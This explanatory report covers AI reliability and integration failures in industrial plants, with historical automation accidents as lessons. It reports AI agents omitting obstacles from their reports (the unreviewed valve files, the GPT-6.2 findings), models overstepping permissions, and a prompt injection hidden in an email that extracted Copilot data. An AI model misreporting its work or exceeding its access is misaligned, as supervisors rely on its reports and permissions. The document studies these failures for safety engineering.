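A supervisor asks an AI maintenance agent to check the inspection records of twelve pressure relief valves. The agent can't open two of the files, but it reports that it has reviewed the records and found no overdue inspections, which is true of the ten files it read. The supervisor approves the restart based on that report.

OpenAI found a tendency of this kind in two models it released in November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

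The instructions that OpenAI wrote for Codex partly remedied a fault that began in the model. A company that builds a maintenance assistant on GPT-6.2 Astra does not automatically get those instructions, so it would have to write its own and test whether they work for inspection records as well as for code.

Robots can also leave a task partly finished without anyone noticing. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a second model that monitors the robot's work. It now judges success or failure from continuous video instead of still images, so it can catch problems partway through a task, such as spills. This should help, although the two models may miss the same errors. For sorting metal parts, a scale under the container would be a cheap check that works quite differently.

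### Why 96% success is not a safety rate

In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported one of the few factory trials of a general robot model. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. One model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

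The 96% is hard to interpret even as a measure of reliability. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the task took or the pace of the line. The true rate is probably very close to 96% if the robots succeeded in 9,600 out of 10,000 attempts, but it could easily be as low as 80% if they succeeded in 24 out of 25.

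Even with more attempts, the figure would not measure safety, because success depends only on where the bracket ends up. An attempt counts as a success if the robot places the bracket in the right container, even if it hits a technician's hand on the way.

Most tasks in the Artificial Analysis test have the same limitation. For example, carrying a box to a shelf counts as a success if the box rests on the right shelf and the robot has taken its hands away, regardless of what the robot bumped into earlier. The walking task comes closer to measuring safety, since the robot has to reach its goal without moving a package, and every model did this every time. XDOF has people record collisions as well as success, which is more useful to a safety engineer. But to estimate risk from a collision count, the engineer also needs to know what the robot hit, how hard, and how often people are within reach.

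Benchmarks also set much lower standards than a plant would. Playground treats a task as saturated, or more or less solved, once the best system completes it at least 80% of the time. The share of saturated tasks across five benchmarks rose from 25% to 43% in three months. But a palletiser that handles 5,000 items a day would fail 1,000 times a day at an 80% success rate, and 200 times at 96%.

Google DeepMind's release also reported 99.5% "jailbreak resistance", meaning resistance to instructions that disguise an unsafe request as a routine one. Readers could mistake this percentage, too, for a safety rate, but a robot can injure somebody without receiving a malicious instruction. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) points out that the figure is for Gemini 4 Argon, not the model that moved the arms in the Mercedes-Benz trial.

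To estimate the rate of dangerous events, engineers would have to count them directly, and they are hopefully rare. If n independent attempts under the same conditions produce no dangerous event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because even at that rate, n attempts would produce none about 5% of the time. XDOF can run 480 attempts in a day. After one day without a dangerous event, the rate could still be about 0.6%, or 31 events a day on a palletiser that handles 5,000 items. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million attempts without a dangerous event. At 480 a day, that would take 17 years, and the result would apply only to one version of the model under the conditions of the test.

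## Failures that begin where the model meets other components

If a maintenance assistant gives the same wrong answer after the integrator installs a different model, the error probably began outside the model. A model in a plant depends on other software for all its inputs and actions, so there are many places where the error could have started. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that a changed tool format, an updated document collection, a monitor that responds too late or overly broad permissions can undermine an otherwise capable model.

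### What passes across each connection

An assistant that answers from manuals usually looks for relevant passages by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text. Software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the technician's question the same way and gives the model the few passages whose embeddings are closest. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. Unless someone sets a minimum score, the search returns the closest passages even if they are poor matches.

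*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a firm whose document search failed for nine days. A scheduled job re-indexed the documents with a new embedding program while questions still went through the old one, so the embeddings of questions and documents were no longer comparable. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search still returned the usual number of passages, and the model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents until a user complained.

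Software also converts sensor readings before the model receives them. A pressure transmitter typically sends a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, which the software converts to bar using the transmitter's range. Suppose a technician replaces a 0–10 bar transmitter with a 0–16 bar one and nobody updates the software. At a true pressure of 8 bar, the new transmitter sends 12 milliamps, which the software converts to 5 bar, so the model recommends raising the pressure. An alarm for impossible values doesn't trigger because 5 bar is plausible, and the trend on the screen has the right shape but is 37.5% too low. This mistake would mislead a conventional controller just as badly, but when the system includes a model, staff who see a strange recommendation may suspect the model first and check the transmitter last.

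A tool is a function in other software that the model can call. The model writes the function's name and inputs, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result. This breaks when only one side changes. For example, an update to a maintenance database might make it return records 50 at a time. The model looks up open work permits on a boiler, gets only the first 50, and wrongly reports that nobody is working inside it because the permit for a welder inside the boiler is the 51st.

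Tools can also be unavailable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer support agent that looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. When the order system limits the number of requests, the agent sometimes gives generic advice instead. The customer gets a reasonable answer and can't tell that the agent could have given a better one.

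Permissions determine which actions the surrounding software will carry out for the model. Staff notice on the first day if they are too narrow, because the agent can't do its work, but permissions that are too broad cause no symptoms. An integrator might give a maintenance assistant an engineer's account so that it can read controller settings, although the same account can also change them. Commissioning tests show that the assistant does its job, and the extra permission matters only when the model oversteps, as Claude models did in Anthropic's misconfigured security tests, or when somebody plants an instruction in a document the model reads. Ezell and colleagues report both problems. An agent with remote access to a user's machine left the computer unusable, and testers extracted sensitive data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by hiding instructions in an email.

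A fast model can still act on old data. Some gateways, the devices that pass readings from plant equipment to other networks, repeat the last value when they lose contact with a sensor. If the gateway also stamps each copy with the current time, a ten-minute-old reactor temperature of 182°C can look one second old. Supervisors may not question the flat line because they like to see a steady temperature. Delays that slow the whole system are easier to notice. In eight of the ten timeout incidents that Paul and Nandy collected, one slow tool cut the system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes.

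In larger systems, a program called an orchestrator splits a job into steps, assigns each step to a model or tool, passes the results along and decides when to stop. It can lose conditions when it splits the job. Suppose a supervisor writes "Drain tank 4, but only after the tanker has disconnected", and the orchestrator sends one agent to check the tanker and another to drain the tank. Both agents report success, even though the tank drained before the tanker disconnected. Even if each handover preserves everything that matters 99% of the time, a job with ten handovers will lose something important about once in ten runs. Orchestrators can also fail to stop. In one of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a tool returned a malformed reply and the system kept retrying all weekend, at a cost of $2,400.

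### One old procedure, from the index to the shop floor

Pan and colleagues sketch a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The following example illustrates this case with invented details.

In March a plant fits a second accumulator, a vessel that stores hydraulic fluid under pressure, to one of its presses. An engineer issues revision 5 of the isolation procedure, which tells technicians to bleed both accumulators before opening a pipe. Revision 4 mentions only the original one.

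Every night, a program copies new documents from a list of folders into the assistant's index. The engineer saves revision 5 in a new folder that isn't on the list. The program copies the new documents from the listed folders and finishes without an error, but revision 4 stays in the index.

In June a technician asks how to isolate the press to change a seal. The search finds revision 4 with a similarity of 0.81. Revision 5 would have scored about the same, because the two texts are nearly identical and similarity measures subject matter rather than age. To save space, the search tool removes the page header, which held the revision number and date, before passing the text on.

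The model turns the passage into five clear steps. The summary is accurate, so it passes an automated check against the retrieved text. The plant's dashboard shows that the index is online, the search took a fifth of a second and there were no errors. The steps reassure the technician, who has followed them many times before. The technician bleeds one accumulator and loosens a pipe fitting while the other accumulator is still at 200 bar.

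A different model would probably have produced the same instruction. Even with the revision number, it could not have identified revision 4 as out of date without the plant's register of current documents. The simplest remedy would be for the search tool to pass on the revision number with every passage and reject any passage whose number doesn't match the register. Before March that check would have found nothing wrong, which may be why nobody built it.

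### Failures that set off no alarm

Paul and Nandy's collection is the most detailed count of failures in compound AI systems, which combine components such as a search tool, a model and an orchestrator. It covers 150 incidents from January 2024 to December 2025, of which 97 come from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymised reports by firms. Paul and Nandy each coded every incident independently, then reconciled their differences. They sorted the incidents into 23 types within five categories, according to the boundary between components where each failure began.

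| Category | Incidents | Share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | Stale or mismatched index (10.7%) |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | Invented content after poor retrieval (8.0%) |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | One slow service holding up the rest (6.7%) |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries or deadlock (6.0%) |
| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | Data changing type between components (5.3%) |

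In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs while passing every health check. Staff took 4.2 days on average to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Health checks measure whether a component responds, how quickly, and how often it reports an error, so a search tool that returns the wrong manual in a fifth of a second passes them.

A maintenance assistant that answers 40 questions a day would give 168 answers in 4.2 days. The true average delay is probably longer, because Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented cause, which leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet.

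They also tested remedies by injecting faults into a six-component system. They ran one scenario for each of the 23 types 100 times with and without each remedy. Checks placed between components caught 73% of silent failures. A "circuit breaker", which cuts off a component after five failures in 30 seconds, reduced the average number of components an error reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Systems with at least three remedies recovered in 8.4 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with unstructured monitoring, which the researchers call a naive baseline.

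These results come from one testbed with two small, older models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, and the researchers warn against treating them as guarantees. The checks would also miss some silent failures. One check blocked retrieved passages if their average similarity was below 0.62. At the firm with the mismatched index, similarity fell to 0.41, so a similar check would have caught the problem almost immediately. It would have missed the old press procedure, which scored 0.81, and so would the other check, which compares the answer with the retrieved text.

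A circuit breaker also needs a fallback response. In the test system, it sent a prepared response for 30 seconds before trying the component again. A help desk can send an apology during that time, but for a reactor, someone has to work out in advance which valve positions are safe.

### Why incident counts cannot give the model's share

The study's figures, 20.7% for generation and 79.3% for everything else, don't measure how failures divide between the model and the components around it. Paul and Nandy included only systems with at least two interacting AI components, so they would have excluded a single model that misreads a camera image and sends a robot the wrong way. They sorted every case by a boundary between components, which left no category for a model that fails on its own. The generation category also includes many errors that began with poor retrieval.

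The admission rule alone could change the answer substantially. Suppose somebody added 150 incidents from systems with only one AI component, and 100 of them began in the model. Even if all 31 generation failures also began in the model, the model's share would rise from 21% to 44% without any model getting worse.

In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a larger sample of 705 failures that users of three families of open models (DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen) reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. They attribute 45.7% of the failures to environment and infrastructure, such as incompatible software libraries or too little memory, and 25.4% to the way users configured or used the model. (Their table gives 320 of 705 for the first category, which is 45.4%.) Paul and Nandy cite the 45.7% figure as the share of failures that come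 from infrastructure "rather than model defects".

The data can't support that contrast. People who run an open model on their own computers have to install everything themselves, and 61.1% of the reported failures were crashes. A firm that uses a hosted model leaves most of that work to the supplier. Yu and colleagues also searched for words such as "error", "crash" and "fail", then excluded general questions and anything they couldn't confirm as a failure. A user who gets a wrong answer about valve maintenance may never think to file a bug report.

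More importantly, the researchers' list of causes has no entry for a trained model that is simply wrong. In 239 cases the symptom was incorrect functionality, mostly garbled, repetitive or inaccurate text. The researchers attributed all of these to causes such as a library, a setting, a damaged file, reduced numerical precision or a programming bug, and classified none as "unknown". The list itself must be part of the reason. As installation became easier, incorrect functionality also rose from 14.0% of reported failures for Llama 2 to 29.4% for Llama 3.

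*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) instead draws on public records of 36 incidents, from sources such as court documents, regulators' files, company reports and the press. It also includes 14 synthetic cases, which it leaves out of its frequency claims. Nineteen of the 36 incidents (53%) were silent, close to Paul and Nandy's 51%. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because five of the 19 belong to a category for failures of measurement, which Bajaj defines as silent. Without that category, the share is 14 out of 31, or 45%. The collection also includes the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved accounting software from 1999 and no trained model.

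Bajaj's counts depend on the rule used to classify incidents. In 2023 a New York lawyer submitted a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj classifies such incidents under safety and compliance because nobody checked the output before it had consequences, but acknowledges that the mechanism was model hallucination. Two incidents raised this question of classification, and moving both to the model category would increase it from four incidents to six, or from 11% to 17% of the public cases.

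Researchers can classify the same event differently. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. Pan and colleagues class this mainly as a failure of a technical component. Bajaj classes it as a failure of the system's ability to check itself, since nothing compared the chatbot's claims with the airline's actual policy. Both descriptions are accurate. Similarly, Paul and Nandy count a stale index as a retrieval failure, while Bajaj counts it as an integration failure.

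Studies of AI agents working in teams have similar problems. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of such teams at work and identified 14 types of failure. About 44% of the failures concerned system design, 32% coordination between agents and 24% checking of the results. The researchers were looking for patterns that better design could fix, which helps explain why design accounts for the largest share. Their categories also do not all apply to other systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep their own private records, and several of the 14 types, such as losing the shared conversation history, do not arise there.

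*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Most failures lay in correcting errors and reaching agreement, and fewer were isolated mistakes in the first round. But the sample contains only failed runs, so any first-round mistake in it is also one the group failed to correct. Successful runs may have contained just as many first-round mistakes.

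| Study | Cases | Largest category | What the study's rules exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and Nandy | 150 incidents | Retrieval, 25.3% | Systems with one AI component; failures with no documented cause |
| Yu and colleagues | 705 bug reports | Environment and infrastructure, 45.7% | Hosted models; a trained model being wrong as a cause |
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 runs by agent teams | System design, about 44% | Agents working alone |
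| Bajaj | 36 public incidents | Safety and compliance, 36% | Failures that leave no public record |

The big public databases don't solve this problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined 9,705 entries from three of them, each represented by one media article, and classified what people reportedly did afterwards, such as suing, restricting the system or denying responsibility. A news article can often support this classification, though a reported promise may never have been kept. But it seldom reveals whether the fault was in the model or in a tool. Ezell and colleagues point out that investigators would need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools, which firms rarely publish.

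These counts don't give failure rates either. Twenty reported failures in retrieval and ten in permissions might mean that retrieval is twice as dangerous, or only that far more systems use it. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives to identify causes but do not calculate rates from them.

### Keeping the model and changing the software around it

Experiments avoid some of these problems because a researcher can hold the model fixed and vary everything else. Researchers call the software around the model a harness or a scaffold. According to *MedicalHarness* (2026), this software controls what the model sees, how its actions are carried out and when a task ends. The study compares harnesses on medical tasks while keeping the model, the tasks and the time limit the same.

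The harness can have a large effect on a model's performance. *SpatialBench* (2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on biology data analysis with three harnesses. The model's accuracy was 61.7% with one built by the company Latch, 48.1% with Claude Code and 38.4% with a basic setup. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects similar comparisons, including one in which Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 percentage points on software repairs and another in which cutting the number of tools from 15 to 2 raised success from 80% to 100%. However, these public comparisons usually change several things at once, so they don't show which part of the harness made the difference.

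Changing the model can matter as much as changing the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved between 23.2% and 38.8% of a set of software problems depending on the harness, a range of about 16 points. With one harness held fixed, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised the success rate from 49.0% to 73.2%, or 24 points. Cemri and colleagues found gains of 9.4 and 15.6 points from redesigning agent teams without changing the model, but they also found that swapping the model changed the mix of failures.

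In small experiments, chance variation can look like an effect of the harness. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models with four harnesses on the same 15 customer service tasks. Changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267 (four tasks), but the noise from running a combination only once was about 0.133 (two tasks).

Whether an integrator can choose a model before choosing the software around it (the harness) depends on how much the ranking of models changes between harnesses, which varies by job. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models rank under different harnesses, on a scale where higher values mean closer agreement. Agreement was 0.852 for a benchmark of reproducing scientific results but only 0.151 for one of web browsing, though both estimates are uncertain. Switching harnesses also changed which tasks a model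 solved without changing its overall score. At a plant, a new harness could leave the average score unchanged but move errors from routine paperwork to isolation procedures.

These experiments all measure how well a system works, whereas *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured scores on four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Six models answered the questions directly and through three kinds of scaffold, giving 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered measured safety by 7.3 points.

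The safety score dropped because map-reduce usually left out the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question, so the copies of the model treated it as an open question. Another copy then had to turn their replies into a choice. Changing the format of a question can move a safety score by 5 to 20 points on its own, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models behaved less safely. For a plant, the missing text matters more than the score, because software that drops answer options without an error message could also drop an instruction such as "do not exceed 6 bar".

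Gringras found that scaffold choice explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for benchmark choice. The 0.5% is weak evidence for blaming the model, because it depends on which scaffolds the study included, and two of the three made almost no difference. Averages also hide effects that cancel out. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so an integrator who tested the scaffold with one of these models could not have reliably predicted its effect on the other.

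Published scores are therefore a risky basis for choosing a model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* notes that vendors' reported scores are consistently higher than the best open-source results, partly because vendors tune the surrounding software. A plant that connects the same model to simpler software may not get the same performance. Many developers don't check this closely. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 people who build software on other companies' models and surveyed 86. Most knew about the safety concerns, but they often took inadequate precautions when preparing a project and selecting a model, and poor documentation made these steps harder. An integrator could spend a few days testing two candidate models inside the plant's own software on a hundred real maintenance questions, including some about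 procedures that changed last month.

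## What past automation accidents show about integration and supervision

After an accident with an older control system, investigators could often take the equipment apart, read its program and reproduce the failure, but few AI incidents leave such good evidence. The older cases also show how much people notice when watching a machine that is usually right, which matters wherever a plant relies on a supervisor to catch a model's mistakes.

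### Thirty-four control-system failures

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents in which control systems failed. Its *Out of control* (2003) describes 12 of them in detail, including a fatal crushing, an amputation, gas releases and an acid spill. The percentages below come from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004), a summary for building managers, and show the share of incidents whose primary cause arose at each stage. The incident numbers are calculated from the percentages, and the last column shows what a similar mistake might look like at the palletiser.

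| Stage | Share | Incidents | Kind of mistake | Palletiser example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 | Nobody worked out correctly what the system had to do, or how reliably | The requirements mention people on only one side of the cell |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 | Somebody altered the system or its surroundings without rechecking safety | The plant adds a wrapping machine on the unwatched side |
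| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 | The requirement was right, but the equipment or program did not meet it | The arm restarts by itself after a power cut |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 | Staff used the system wrongly or neglected it | Nobody cleans the scanner's window |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 | The design was right, but somebody fitted or tested it badly | An electrician wires the gate switch so that a broken wire reads as a closed gate |

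IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design*, a trade article, describes the 44% as cases of incorrectly specified equipment. HSE's category is broader. A plant can have a specification failure even when it buys exactly the scanner it asked for, if it asked for the wrong thing.

FMLink's conclusion that about three-fifths of all control-system failures are present before operation begins is too strong. HSE chose the 34 incidents to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so preventable mistakes were bound to be common among them. Even if the incidents were a random sample, the true share of failures attributed to specification could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. The analysis also dates from 1995, and HSE left it unchanged in the 2003 edition, although it considers the lessons still valid.

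We also can't tell from the stages which company made the mistake. Installation, operation and later changes mostly happen on site and account for 41% of the incidents. If the plant or its integrator also wrote every specification, the site's share would rise to 85%. Specification is easy to choose in hindsight, since after almost any accident somebody can write a requirement that would have prevented it.

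Individual investigations are more informative than the percentages because they show what a component did, what the designers of the rest of the system had assumed, and which check would have exposed the mismatch.

### Therac-25: an old defect without its old protection

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, 1993).

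Staff entered each treatment at a keyboard. If they typed very quickly, the machine could fire its high-power beam without the magnets that should have spread it. The cause was a race condition, a defect in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. According to *The Worst Computer Bugs in History*, an account by the software company SmartBear, a hospital physicist reproduced the fault by entering data extremely fast and measured more than 100 times the expected dose.

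The earlier Therac-20 had the same defect, but its hardware safety controls prevented harm. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied on software instead. The hardware controls were partly responsible for the Therac-20's record, which may have made relying on software seem reasonable. A tester could have found the defect by running the Therac-20 software with the hardware controls disconnected and typing fast enough to trigger it.

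People were also slow to recognise the overdoses. The Therac-25 at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, was modified in September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. In December a patient there developed stripes of reddened skin on her hip, and staff kept treating her. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged the malfunction until after later accidents.

The case supports both sides of the argument over whether failures arise in the model or at the site. Those overdoses would not have happened if the software had been free of the race condition, or if the same software had run behind the Therac-20's protective hardware. A plant can repeat the manufacturer's mistake by moving a model from a fenced robot to an unfenced one because of its clean record. Replacing the lost protection may also be difficult. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that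 software often controls the remaining hardware backups.

### Ariane 501: software from a slower rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The project had taken this system almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

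*ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry report, traces the failure to software that aligned the rocket's inertial reference unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this software kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the project kept it so that both rockets would run the same software. One of the software's variables depended on horizontal speed, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5. The value became too large for the 16-bit format the software was converting it to, and the unit's processor shut down.

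Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. To limit the processor's workload, they left the other three unprotected because they believed those values could never get too large, which was true of horizontal speed on Ariane 4.

The rest of the system treated any such error as a random hardware fault, for which switching to a backup is sensible. But the backup had identical software and had stopped about a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

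Nobody had tested the unit against Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of its specification. The engineers had planned to include the real unit in simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 they decided to simulate it in software instead. Lions concludes that a ground test with the expected flight data would have exposed the failure, and that including the real unit in the full simulations could have too.

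The supplier had followed its specification, including the instruction to shut down the processor after an error, but the documents did not state the limits within which the software worked. Lions argues that such a statement should be mandatory for every mission-critical device. Engineers call these limits assumptions of use, meaning the conditions under which a supplier's safety claims hold. McDermid and colleagues propose that developers describe how their models tend to go wrong, which would give integrators similar information.

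### Boeing 737 MAX: pilots as the backup

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. False readings of this angle triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

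Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators identified nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single angle sensor. On the flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS responded to the false reading as Boeing had designed it to, by tilting the aircraft nose-down. The pilots corrected it and MCAS tilted it down again, more than 20 times in six minutes.

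Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counter it at once. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, describes how Boeing tested this assumption. In a simulator, Boeing moved the horizontal tail as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but it didn't simulate the faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the sensor fault also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off speed and altitude alerts, so those pilots had a much harder problem to diagnose than the pilots in the simulator.

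A different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft one flight earlier. They turned off the electric trim, which disabled MCAS, and completed the flight by adjusting the tail manually. The next crew didn't find this solution. These two flights show how much the chance of catching an error (c in the earlier formula for expected harm) can depend on who is on duty.

The successful crew reported the speed and altitude alerts to an engineer, but the repair instructions for those alerts did not include testing the sensor's values. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed would have led the engineer to that test. Boeing's certified design included this alert. But the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen. Neither Boeing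 nor the US aviation regulator noticed the discrepancy before the aircraft entered service. The pilots' manuals and training didn't mention MCAS.

Whether the MCAS accidents were component failures depends on what counts as the component. The software followed its specification, but combining it with a single sensor made a dangerous design. For an airline, the component was the whole aircraft. A plant that buys a robot with a built-in model is in a similar position, because the robot's maker has already done most of the integration.

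### Tempe: a disabled brake and a distracted driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own automated driving system to a Volvo and put a safety driver in the front seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

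| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
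| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Safety driver turns the wheel |

The system detected the woman in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. This second fault was in the connection between classification and path prediction. If the software had kept her positions, it might have predicted the collision even without a stable classification. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep them. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

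Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second, and the system did not alert the driver that it was delaying braking, even though Uber had left emergencies to the driver. If even the hardest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

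Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving the car, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. Volvo had an interest in a favorable result and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by the British firm Thatcham Research also found that the standard car would avoid the collision or slow down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together.

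The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving and looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. Five months earlier, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars, after a tablet made it easier to record events. Cameras filmed the remaining driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

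The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. That ranking is debatable, because the same investigation concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and Uber relied on the driver to do this as its last safeguard.

### Two ways to prevent each accident

Each accident could probably have been prevented in more than one way, as the table below shows.

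| Accident | Change to the component | Change to what surrounded it |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Remove the race condition | Keep the hardware safety controls |
| Ariane 501 | Protect the conversion, or stop the alignment software at lift-off | Test the real unit with Ariane 5's trajectory |
| 737 MAX | Make MCAS compare both angle sensors | Test pilots with the full set of alerts, then change the training and alerts |
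| Tempe | Keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes | Leave the Volvo's emergency braking on |

The right-hand column doesn't prove that integration is the main problem, because with hindsight we could fill it in for almost any accident. Every accident gets past the existing checks, so an investigator can nearly always name another check that would have stopped it. Investigators also rarely study cases in which the surrounding system catches a component's fault. The Therac-20, for example, had the same race condition as the Therac-25 but would not appear in a list of fatal overdoses. Four famous accidents can therefore show how component faults and integration failures combine, but not which is more common.

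### The work that automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why human backups often perform poorly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, including watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs. People struggle to stay attentive when almost nothing happens. To take over well, they also need practice and an up-to-date picture of the process, and automation deprives them of both. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

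Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than other evidence. It can lead a supervisor to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Automation complacency, the term used in the Tempe investigation, means monitoring a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation and shipping. It also reviews research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when they are rarer.

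The Tempe driver had completed the same route 73 times with the automated system driving. On her first lap that evening, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the road where the crash later happened, and nothing went wrong. Experience had given her little reason to think looking away was dangerous. A supervisor of a palletiser with a one-in-a-million error rate would have similarly little reason to keep watching.

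More recent experiments with AI advice found similar effects among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. After ten correct suggestions, 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

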